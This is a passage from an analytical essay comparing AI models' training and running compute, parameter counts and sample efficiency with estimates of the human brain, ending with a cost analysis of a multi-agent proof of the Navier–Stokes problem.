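Counting only the final training run also understates the computing that the models needed, since a company has to find a good method first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Boaz's rental price for a 2020 data-centre card works out to 10^18 FLOP per dollar at peak speed. At that price, $9 billion buys 9 × 10^27 FLOP, 18 times as much as Grok 4's training used. Part of this research computing corresponds to what evolution and culture did for people, which an estimate of the brain's computing over one lifetime leaves out.

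### Learning from little experience and on the job

The models fall furthest short of people in how efficiently they learn from experience. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap in sample efficiency a millionfold. It estimates that a person learns from about 200 million tokens, and compares this with 30 trillion for a language model. Those numbers differ by a factor of only 150,000, and the factor for Kimi K2 is 78,000, but both gaps are enormous. Two hundred million tokens is about 2.3 hours of speech a day for 20 years, which seems fair for language but leaves out everything that people see and do, and whatever evolution built in.

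Training GPT-3 took as much computation as running it at speaking pace for about 9,000 years. The gap has grown since then, and for Kimi K2 the figure is over 400,000 years.

Vegesna and colleagues think networks should be far larger for the amount of data they get. They trained networks repeatedly on small fixed datasets and fitted a formula for the error. Like the Chinchilla study's formula, theirs has one term for error that no model can avoid, one for the model's size and one for the number of tokens. They added a penalty for overfitting and a gain from averaging the predictions of several networks. The penalty grows as a larger network sees the same data more often, but it stays manageable if training uses much stronger weight decay than usual, which pulls the parameters towards zero.

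For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP, the formula recommends about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule, or nearly 2 × 10^15 in total. This supports Cannell's and Hinton's view that a learner with little data should have many parameters. But the researchers tested their training settings at only 16 times the compute they had fitted them on, and 10^29 FLOP is 200 times Grok 4's training run. The brain also manages with much less. Training a network with 10^14 parameters once through 200 million tokens would take:

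6 × 10^14 parameters × 2 × 10^8 tokens = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than it took to train GPT-3. A company could easily afford that much computation, but nobody knows how to use it to train a system with a person's abilities.

Current models also learn poorly on the job. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters when training ends, so anything it learns at work has to stay in its context window, the text it can refer to while it runs. GPT-3's window held about three pages. Boaz objected in 2022 that an employer needs someone who remembers last week and last year, and doesn't want to "continuously simulate their first day at work". Kimi K3.1 Pro's window holds a million tokens, which is 83 hours of speech, or about two working weeks.

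A model can figure out a lot within a window of that size. In one of Kimi's internal tests, K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking and improved the walker over 167 rounds of work and 420 reviews. At first the simulated person collapsed within seconds, and by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. When changing the training rewards failed to improve the arm movements, the model ran separate experiments to find out how the simulator behaved. Kimi chose this example to advertise the model, but it is still evidence that such systems do more than repeat what they learned in training. The work doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model benefits from the experience in its next project only if someone saves its notes or trains it again.

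### Smaller models for the same skill

The number of parameters needed for a fixed score has fallen quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Densing law of LLMs*. They trained a series of small reference models and worked out how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's test scores. Dividing that size by the model's real size gives its "capability density":

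density = parameters a reference model would need ÷ parameters the model has

The highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.5 months, so the size needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of about 11 a year. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance drops by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Faster chips, better serving software and competition also lower prices, so prices fall faster than models shrink.

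The densing law can't hold for everything a model does. LLaMA-13B matched GPT-3 on standard tests in February 2023. If the size needed to do this had kept halving every 3.5 months, a model with 1.4 million parameters would be enough by December 2026. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, LLaMA-13B could store more than 3 gigabytes, but the smaller model could store less than a megabyte, which is too little for the facts in an encyclopaedia however much training improves. A small model can match a large one's test scores by learning the skills that the tests measure, while lacking much of what else the large one learned.

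Recent results fit this. *JFinBench* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on Japanese financial certification exams without letting them look anything up. Scores rose with total parameter count, with a correlation of 0.82, and for most models the most common cause of failure was missing knowledge. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models with a trillion or more parameters, though it is about half their size, and extra training raised Kimi K3's score by 3.5 points without adding parameters. *K2-Horizon* reports that its model, with 23 billion active parameters, was among the top two open-weight models on six benchmarks of tool use and long tasks, which depend less on stored facts. Three of its four rivals used 40 to 55 billion. The model did less well at web browsing and open-ended tasks.

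Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed separating a model's ability to think from its knowledge. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that current models are so large because they memorise the internet, much of which is rubbish. He wanted to keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look things up when it needs to. He guessed that in 20 years, people could have a very productive conversation with a core of about a billion parameters.

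By the one-to-one rule, Karpathy's core would be the size of a honeybee's brain. At speaking pace it would need 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s, about half the middle estimate for a bee. But at 2 bits per parameter it could hold only 250 megabytes of knowledge, compared with the 10 to 100 gigabytes that Byrnes allows for an adult. Looking up the rest works well for a date or a formula, but less well when the difficulty is noticing that an obscure result bears on a problem, because a model can't search for an idea it has never encountered. Karpathy's figure of a billion parameters is an informed guess, since nobody has built a core like this and shown that it keeps a large model's range of abilities.

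Much smaller networks have done well on puzzles. In 2025, Wang and colleagues published the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, a network with 27 million parameters that learned to solve hard Sudokus and mazes from about 1,000 examples of each. It also solved 40 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which involve working out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. A few months later, in *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau got 45 per cent with 7 million parameters, well ahead of DeepSeek R1, which has about 96,000 times as many. Both networks make up for their small size with repeated computation, applying the same few layers many times to improve a draft answer.

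The main criticism is that each network can do only the kind of puzzle it was trained for. The Sudoku network can't do mazes, and neither can read a sentence. The 27-million-parameter network scored 32 per cent on unpublished puzzles when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the grid test, examined it. An ordinary network of the same size did nearly as well, and most of the benefit came from repeatedly refining the answer. The 27-million-parameter network had also trained on the example grids from the puzzles it was tested on. Like Braun's chess network, which has 6.32 million parameters, these networks show that some reasoning needs very little hardware when the task is fixed. They are weak evidence of how much a system needs if it has to handle a new task every hour.

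Meanwhile, the leading models keep growing. From K2 to K3, Moonshot AI nearly tripled the total parameters and more than tripled the active ones, even though K3's design made training about 2.5 times as efficient. Developers have used better methods mostly to build more capable models, so the size of the largest model is a poor guide to how small a model with the same skills could be.

### Many agents on one problem

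For the hardest work that AI has done, the running cost of one copy is a serious underestimate. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. It proved that a smoothly moving fluid, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents, copies of the model that could run code and send each other messages. They found it about 88 hours after the first agents started, and wrote approximately 130 billion tokens:

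1.3 × 10^11 tokens ÷ (88 × 3,600 seconds) = 410,000 tokens per second

That averages 41 tokens per second for each agent, 12 times the pace of speech. A person who talked for 2,000 hours a year would need 5,400 years to say as much, or 135 careers of 40 years.

The comparison comes out very differently in FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs this much computation during a career's working hours:

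40 years × 2,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI has not published the model's size, so the table tries several assumptions.

| Assumption | FLOP for the proof | Careers at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Output only, 104 billion active parameters (as in Kimi K3) | 3 × 10^22 | 0.1 |
| Output only, 800 billion active parameters | 2 × 10^23 | 0.7 |
| The same, with ten tokens read for each one written | 2 × 10^24 | 8 |
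| $1 million to $10 million at 10^18 FLOP per dollar | 10^24 to 10^25 | 3 to 35 |

The estimate in the last row is based on cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with the executives' figure. The estimates based on output are probably too low, because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and so had a lot to read. The estimate based on cost may be too high, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

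So the agents wrote as much as people would say in 135 careers, but probably used only as much computation as a brain uses in between a tenth of a career and a few dozen careers. This range depends more on the estimate of the brain's computing power than on any assumption in the table. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, the range becomes 10 to 3,500 careers. If it performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the highest estimate is about a third of a career.

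The amount of computation also varies widely between problems. For the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, nearly 100 agents found a similar breakdown with no outside force in about 50 hours. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI then gave the Euler solution to the Navier–Stokes agents, and its staff used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups of agents. The company had also started the project after hearing a rumour that two such problems had been solved. The FLOP count leaves out all this help, which may have saved a lot of searching.

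Together, the agents needed between 9 × 10^16 and 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s for their output alone while they worked, roughly 100 to 700 times Carlsmith's figure for one brain. A single agent writing at the same speed as each of them would have needed a century to produce as many tokens. The hardware needed for this kind of work therefore depends on how quickly it must be finished.
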